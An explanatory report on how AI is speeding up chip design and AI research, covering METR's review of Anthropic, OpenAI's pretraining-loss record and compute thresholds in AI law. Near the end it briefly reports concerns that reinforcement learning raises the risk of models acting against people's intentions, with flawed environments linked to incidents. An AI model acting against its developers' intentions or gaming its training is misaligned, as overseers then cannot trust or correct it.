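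Both sides may be right about the chips they tested. Google trained its policy on TPU blocks and then used it on newer ones, which probably resemble them, while the public designs are general-purpose processors. Outsiders can't check this, because Google keeps its TPU designs private and software licences forbid Google to publish comparisons with commercial tools. *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 and didn't get any. Goldie and colleagues complain that they can't repeat Cheng and colleagues' main tests, because some of the designs are private and they never received the files for the others. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* results.

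### How much a better layout is worth

The dispute may matter less for the speed of AI research than its intensity suggests. In Cheng and colleagues' nine newer cases, the most efficient layout from any method used 0.4% to 8% less power than pretrained AlphaChip's layout.

Differences in speed were also small. On the 7 nm version of Ariane, the slowest signal was supposed to arrive within 900 picoseconds. Seven sets of layouts missed that target by 104 to 144 picoseconds, so the best and worst differed by about 4% in clock speed. Luck mattered at least as much, since ten runs of annealing that differed only in their random numbers missed the target by 70 to 133 picoseconds.

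AlphaChip's cost function was also poor at predicting which layouts would be fast. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, its correlation with final wire length was 0.40, but its correlations with the two timing measures were only 0.05 and 0.09. Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, and note that language models learn by predicting the next word. Even so, much of a search for the lowest cost will go toward improvements that disappear in the finished chip.

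### Simplifying a circuit

AI can also change the circuit itself. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for part of a TPU's matrix multiplication hardware, removing bits that the circuit didn't need. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily. Google added the new version to an upcoming TPU but didn't say how much area or power it saved.

A circuit can have unnecessary bits. For example, the largest product of two 8-bit numbers is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If the circuit carries the product on 20 wires, four of them are always zero, and removing them saves space and power without changing any answer.

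In a real circuit, waste is harder to see and changes are harder to check. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers therefore use tools that can prove two circuits equivalent. This makes automated search much safer, because a mistake that reaches the factory can cause months of delay.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one of AlphaEvolve's counterintuitive circuit designs had gone into the silicon of Google's "next-generation TPUs". If he meant the circuit from the year before, it took at least a year to get from discovery to use in a current chip.

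### Agents that design whole chips

Newer systems do much more of the work. In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. According to 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the system wrote all of the circuit description, the tests and the software that runs on the chip. It could rebuild and recheck the design within 48 hours of most changes to the specification.

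Redwood runs language models with billions of parameters on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that can imitate other circuits at low speed. This can show that the logic works, but it doesn't test the physical layout or the manufacturing. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano. The Jetson is a small computer for devices, so even if the projection holds, it is weak evidence about data-centre chips.

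*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite, a processor also designed by AI agents, had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core in tests before manufacture. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so most of the gain carried over to programs the agents hadn't tuned for. However, the baseline was an in-order core, a simple kind of processor that can't reorder instructions to avoid waiting.

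OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the Jalapeño inference chip in June 2026, and OpenAI says its own models sped up the design. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Built an Nvidia-Beating Inference Chip in Nine Months* reports OpenAI's claim that the chip does up to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* also reports gains in efficiency and throughput over NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

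It's unclear how much of this is due to AI. Jalapeño runs only finished models, so specialisation could explain much of its efficiency, and Broadcom has long designed custom chips. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI. OpenAI also describes the nine months as the time to tape-out in one place and to production in another, and those two milestones could be several months apart.

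Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini, aims to speed up the whole chip-design process. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces the release of a general-purpose version of the language model behind the company's design platform. The model scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agents' programming ability, but the test doesn't measure whether the model designs better chips or finishes them sooner.

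Established suppliers are also developing agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites design and verification agents from Cadence and Siemens, along with HWE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can repair bugs in real hardware designs. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) surveys earlier research systems, including one that writes hardware code in Verilog. Writing and debugging this code has a lot in common with ordinary programming, so chip designers can expect to benefit quickly as coding agents improve.

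### Better chips or shorter design cycles

AI could make a chip better or finish an equally good one sooner, and these gains are easier to compare if both are measured in time. Epoch AI estimates that peak chip speed grows 1.41× a year. At that rate, a layout that makes a chip 5% faster is worth about as much as delivering the chip seven weeks earlier.

Suppose that designing a chip normally takes 18 months and AI cuts this to nine. The company then always has chips that are nine months more advanced:

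1.41^0.75 ≈ 1.29

That is a 29% gain, several times what a better layout seems likely to provide. It's probably an overestimate, because part of the yearly growth comes from better manufacturing technology, which a design team can't bring forward. The gain also comes only once, unless design times keep falling.

Shorter design cycles could also lead to better chips by making it less risky to specialise. A chip designed for one workload can do more work per watt, as in Google's earlier design searches, but if the design takes years, the workload may have changed by the time the chip arrives.

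For these reasons, shorter design cycles look like the larger early gain from AI in chip design. The evidence is still thin, because Jalapeño hasn't been compared with a design made without AI and Redwood hasn't been manufactured.

### What faster design can't change

In the dated example, 13 of the 16 months come after tape-out. If a new chip takes 18 months to design from scratch, it reaches a data centre after 31 months. Halving the design time cuts the total to 22 months, and even instant design would leave 13 months.

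AI may shorten some of the later work, such as testing the first chips or adapting software to them. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) several times as fast. Faster simulations help engineers plan a manufacturing process, but each wafer (the silicon disc that holds many chips) still has to go through every stage of production.

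People also take time to trust a new method. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to accept AlphaChip's layouts, even after they scored better than human experts' layouts on the usual measures. The team had to avoid unnecessary risks, since a faulty chip is far harder to replace than a faulty kernel.

Factory capacity is a separate limit. A circuit that takes up 5% less silicon lets a factory make about 5% more chips from the same number of wafers, so better design can ease a shortage a little. Faster design doesn't ease it, because ten companies that can each design a chip in nine months still compete for the same production lines and scarce memory.

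## What measurements inside AI companies show

Leading AI companies do most of their research in private, so their own records may be a better guide to where the gains are landing than public experiments on kernels and small models. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their pretraining loss had changed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

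A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team used only records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

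METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends a lot on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4, and other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than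 its competitors do.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this a very uncertain guess and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some researchers told METR they had seen early signs that this could change soon.

METR had data that could show which parts of training gained most. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of this data, which includes metrics on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each. But the public report doesn't break down the acceleration by stage. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and most of the other evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

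Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

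### Ruling out some explanations

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. In the accounting equation, additional chips, faster chips and better kernels all raise training compute. If METR counted the operations the chips performed, and not just the hours they ran, none of these can directly explain the extra progress.

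That leaves algorithmic efficiency, broadly defined to include training algorithms, data and reinforcement learning environments. Kernels and schedulers may still have helped indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster algorithms would have to improve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Suppose training compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress. To double the total while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast:

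**before: 1 (compute) + 1 (algorithms) = 2**

**after: 1 (compute) + 3 (algorithms) = 4**

Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, even doubling that pace would raise it ninefold each year.

Researchers' work would have to speed up even more. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of computation for experiments doesn't change, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would therefore require a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

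All of this assumes that AI caused the change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up like this until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off improvement arriving later.

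This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's acceleration is already part of the earlier trend. It is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has sustained the faster pace since then, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking it was AI.

Part of the rise may also have come from introducing a larger family of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and shows that it fits quite well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, the trend still accelerated, but by less. The chart has so few models that it's hard to tell a jump from a steeper slope.

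### How much credit belongs to research compute?

If AI gives a company more ideas and faster code, the company has a good reason to buy or free up more chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% leaves this out. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

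Suppose AI triples the effective amount of labour, and the company responds by tripling its research compute:

**labour: 3^0.55 ≈ 1.83**

**research compute: 3^0.45 ≈ 1.64**

**together: 1.83 × 1.64 ≈ 3**

The effects of AI labour and research compute multiply, so their exponents determine their shares of the combined gain, which are 55% for AI labour and 45% for research compute. METR credits 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that 80% is divided in the same proportions, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

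METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can spend much more on experiments without its final training runs growing any faster. Tadepalli also quotes an Anthropic researcher who feels limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

The calculation assumes that extra computation always costs the same, which Tadepalli concedes is probably wrong. The chips have to come from a limited supply or from other uses, such as serving customers. If the cost rises as the company uses more, it will add less computation, and AI labour will account for more of the combined gain. In this model, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional computation rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles.

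It isn't clear that research compute grew this much. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total covers more than research, and it has grown at roughly the same rate since 2023. Steady growth can't explain why progress sped up in late 2025. Research compute could explain it only if Anthropic had increased it faster than before, perhaps by moving chips from other work.

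Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. The extra experiments would have been much less useful without AI to propose and code them, so METR could reasonably count them as an effect of AI. But the distinction matters for predicting the next gain, because if research compute accounts for nearly half of the progress, a shortage of chips could slow even a company with unlimited automated researchers.

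It also makes kernels more valuable than their effect on a single training run suggests. If better kernels raised utilisation from 40% to 50% in every experiment, research compute would grow by 25%, and the formula gives:

**1.25^0.45 ≈ 1.11**

Software progress would be 11% faster for as long as the company kept those kernels. A 1% saving, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Gemini's training, would speed up progress by less than half a percent.

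### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models in November to support a proposal for shared limits on model capability (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Base models have been through pretraining only, and the paper reports their losses as log-perplexities, another name for the same measure.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. On these fits, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

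Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the record confirms pretraining is still improving. The steepening of the curve is more surprising, because under a scaling law each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should flatten the curve.

Progress was uneven over the period the earlier line covers, however. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop, between late 2022 and early 2023, is about as large as the whole drop along METR's line from 2022 to early 2026. Loss therefore seems to have changed little, on average, for most of the three years after GPT-4, so any return to normal progress would look fast by comparison.

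How much progress does the new rate represent? According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about a year at the new rate and nearly seven years at the old one. Converting the fall into effective compute requires an estimate of the unavoidable loss. This table uses three guesses, and assumes that the rest of the loss shrinks with compute as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers:

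| Assumed unavoidable loss | Remaining loss, GPT-4 | Remaining loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 7× |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 21× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | about 130× |

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Two years of that growth would cover even the last row, and about three years passed between GPT-4 and the break in METR's chart. These numbers are only illustrative, since frontier models may follow a different curve, but they show that a sharp fall in 2026 could have come from OpenAI catching up rather than from an unusual burst of discovery.

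The pseudonymous writer gw makes the same case from public information in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the backlog of ideas from human researchers and then trained larger models with the chips it had accumulated, the result could look like METR's chart. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

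Pachocki's forecast gives some support to this reading. He suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. He would have less reason to describe it as still to come if AI had already caused one in 2026. Coding agents could still have helped OpenAI's engineers get larger runs working.

### Algorithms, data or larger runs?

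A lower loss can come from better algorithms, better data or a larger training run, and the loss record doesn't separate these causes. To separate them, outsiders would need to know at least how much compute OpenAI used for each model, and preferably also how an old training method performs on new data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran that kind of comparison with public methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

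| Source of improvement, 2019–2025 | Total gain in compute efficiency | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better models and training methods | 3.7× | 1.24× |

Data contributed over three times as much as the recipes did. But the models were small, so the test could understate the benefits of algorithms that help more at larger scale, as the Transformer did. Benchmark scores are also noisier than loss. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a fall in OpenAI's loss came mainly from better algorithms.

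The choice of test text could also distort the trend. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and if newer models trained on more code like it, their loss on this sample would fall faster than their loss on ordinary text. If the sample contains code written with earlier models, later models that trained on similar output might also predict it especially well. Measuring loss on ordinary prose too would help show whether the choice of text matters. Kaplan has published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time, so OpenAI's improvement isn't just a peculiarity of its own code.

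Loss also doesn't capture most of what happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't lower its loss either, according to Pachocki. METR's benchmark measure includes gains from reinforcement learning but doesn't separate them from gains from pretraining.

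### Automated work and actual progress

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that the share of this research and development led by Claude under human supervision rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so any errors they share with the systems they rate could affect it.

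The index has risen very quickly. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure progress. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of research instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), by Amdahl's law. In practice, AI also speeds up work that people lead, which would make the gain larger. Because of AI, people also take on tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before, and those can raise the share without adding much progress.

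Kwa gives examples of such tasks at METR, including building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. AI may speed up this kind of work more than twentyfold, but the results are worth far less than ordinary research code.

The same problem affects Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. In an early-2025 experiment, METR found that developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, researchers' total output would be 1.84 to 2.08 times its previous level. Kwa thinks the correction for longer code has probably become less important, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code before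 the latest increases.

Researchers' own impressions are also unreliable. The open-source developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved much since then, and METR could no longer run a similar trial because developers didn't want to work without AI. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised output fourfold. Even if that was accurate, Greenblatt's formula implies that a fourfold increase in labour makes software progress only 2.1 times as fast, unless the company also increases its research compute.

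In April 2026 Anthropic said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." This fits the public experiments, in which agents wrote and tuned code well but were slow to try new kinds of ideas. Every area that depends on software involves engineering, so the earliest gains inside companies may be spread across many areas instead of concentrated in one. A coding agent can speed up work on a data filter, a kernel and the code for a training experiment on the same day.

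## What the gains mean for rules that count training compute

Faster kernels let a developer run the same training operations in less time, while better data and training methods let it reach the same capability with fewer operations. The difference matters for oversight because lawmakers in Europe and the United States mostly use the number of operations to decide which models their AI laws cover.

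### The thresholds in late 2026

Under a compute threshold, a developer counts the operations used to train a model and takes on extra duties once the total passes a set number.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |
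| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, from 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also apply the duties for such models to a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users.

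President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally also covered some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output, before amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

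The compute threshold is still in dispute. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would set it at 10²⁵, but the investor David Sacks objects that this would eventually cover much smaller companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The 100-day training run in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, would pass the EU threshold on its third day and the American ones on its 29th. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will. The model's abilities can't be tested until training has produced a model to test.

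*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives more reasons for rules that count training compute. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find out who is planning one. Scaling laws also let regulators roughly predict how capable a model will be. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts small developers.

### When operations get cheaper

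Better kernels, compilers and chips make each operation cheaper but don't change how many operations a training method needs. A compute threshold therefore applies to the same models as before, but more developers can afford to reach it.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $14 million. If better kernels raise utilisation to 50%, the cost falls to $11 million. If chips then become twice as fast at the same hourly price, it falls below $6 million. More companies therefore cross a fixed threshold each year, which worries Sacks.

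Faster kernels can also make a count too low if regulators calculate it from chip time. An inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long, but still assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is 50%, will miss a fifth of the operations. Counting from the model's size and the number of training tokens avoids this problem.

### When a capability needs fewer operations

Better algorithms and data are harder for a threshold to deal with. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

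**operations needed = starting operations / g^t**

A widely used estimate of *g* for pretraining is 3, and Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the formula gives:

| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

With *g* = 3, the capability drops below the EU's 10²⁵ in just over two years. With *g* = 10, that takes one year.

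California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about 1.2 years ago. If *g* is 3, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations to train at the time now takes about 2.7 × 10²⁵, so California's threshold no longer covers it. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. Three years later, matching the capability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²³ operations if *g* is 3 and only 10²² if *g* is 10.

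The formula assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the biggest gains were much smaller at low compute, so the compute needed for a capability may not keep falling at this pace as the capability spreads to smaller developers. But if automated research speeds up algorithmic progress, as Cotra thinks it already has, *g* is rising and past estimates are too low.

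### Wider access and further advance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines whether it matters if last year's capabilities fall below the threshold, as long as the newest ones stay above it. The paper separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer, including the leaders, can build a more capable model with the compute it already has.

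Suppose a leading company trains with 10²⁷ operations and a smaller one with 10²⁵, and neither buys more chips. If both can use every new method, the smaller company reaches the leader's current capability after 4.2 years with *g* = 3, or two years with *g* = 10. The leader will still have 100 times as much effective compute as the smaller company at that point.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the companies that spend the most on compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. A threshold that covers those companies can therefore give governments an early warning and time to prepare defences before the capabilities spread. Faster algorithmic progress shortens that time, and in this example, going from threefold to tenfold gains halves it.

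The warning also depends on the leaders sharing what they find, and on the new methods spreading slowly enough. A leader's advantage may not offer much protection, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even when better models exist.

### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that regulators should use the number of training operations to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what the developer has to do. A filter can be useful even if it makes some mistakes, and lawmakers can update it.

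Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 Meta model that outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from 2023. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the Llama model and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so a threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

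Hooker suggests thresholds that move, for example by covering a fixed percentage of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures of risk. Choosing how a threshold should move means choosing what it is for. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only the leaders has to rise at about that rate. If it is meant to cover a particular dangerous capability, it has to fall threefold a year or more. Starting from 10²⁶, these two thresholds would be about 150 times apart after two years:

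**to cover the leaders: 10²⁶ × 4² = 1.6 × 10²⁷**

**to cover a fixed capability: 10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵**

A single compute threshold can't both track the leading developers and keep covering every model with a given capability as the compute needed to reach it falls. Existing laws seem better suited to tracking the leaders, since a regulator who kept lowering the threshold would soon be supervising hundreds of ordinary companies.

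The laws also differ in how easily their compute thresholds can change. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and the AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the state's main open decisions. It also argues that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

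### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Compute thresholds were set when pretraining used nearly all of a model's training compute. Training compute is harder to count with reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks.

For example, suppose the trillion-parameter model from earlier generates ten trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating them takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training on them takes another 6 × 10²⁵. Together they add 23% to the 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations of pretraining. California's definition includes reinforcement learning, but is unclear on whether attempts that the developer throws away count. The AI Act's introductory text includes synthetic data generation, which suggests a broad count.

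Even an accurate count would be a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. Regulators can predict a model's strength from scaling laws, but those laws describe pretraining, and the gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the quality of the environments and graders. A company whose agents build better environments could get a much more capable model from the same number of operations.

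A finished model can also do better by using more computation on each answer. Reasoning models have typically gone from about 20% to 80% on a competition mathematics test when they used 100 times as much computation. A trillion-parameter model that uses two operations per parameter for each token needs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ to write 100,000. None of this computation counts as training, and two users of the same model can get quite different levels of ability depending on how much of it they use.

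### Alternatives to counting operations

In 2026, AI companies and researchers proposed several other kinds of limit. Many of these companies and researchers want to "pace the frontier", a phrase from an open letter that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a country build AI above a given level of capability.

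This table compares how the proposals would deal with each kind of gain:

| Rule | Faster kernels and chips | Better pretraining algorithms and data | Better reinforcement learning | More computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Still applies | Misses the gain | Counts the operations but misses better methods | Misses it |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Applies if the developer uses them for larger runs | Applies | Misses it | Misses it |
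| Capability test | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies if testers allow enough computation |
| Limit on research compute | Depends on the unit | Slows the search for them | Slows the search for them | Limits its use in research |

### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI favours a limit based mainly on loss. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and then agree on the next limit. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits with safeguards before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

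OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would get from the first level to the second in only five to six months.

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms and data. It still applies if a developer reaches the same loss with a third of the operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

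But loss doesn't reflect the later stages of training. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI made with reasoning models in between.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal but raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail.

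His main objection is also that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily game the measure by making its reported loss worse while barely reducing the model's real abilities. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

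Comparing companies fairly is another problem, though probably an easier one. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the length of the original text removes the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that this adjustment wouldn't be hard.

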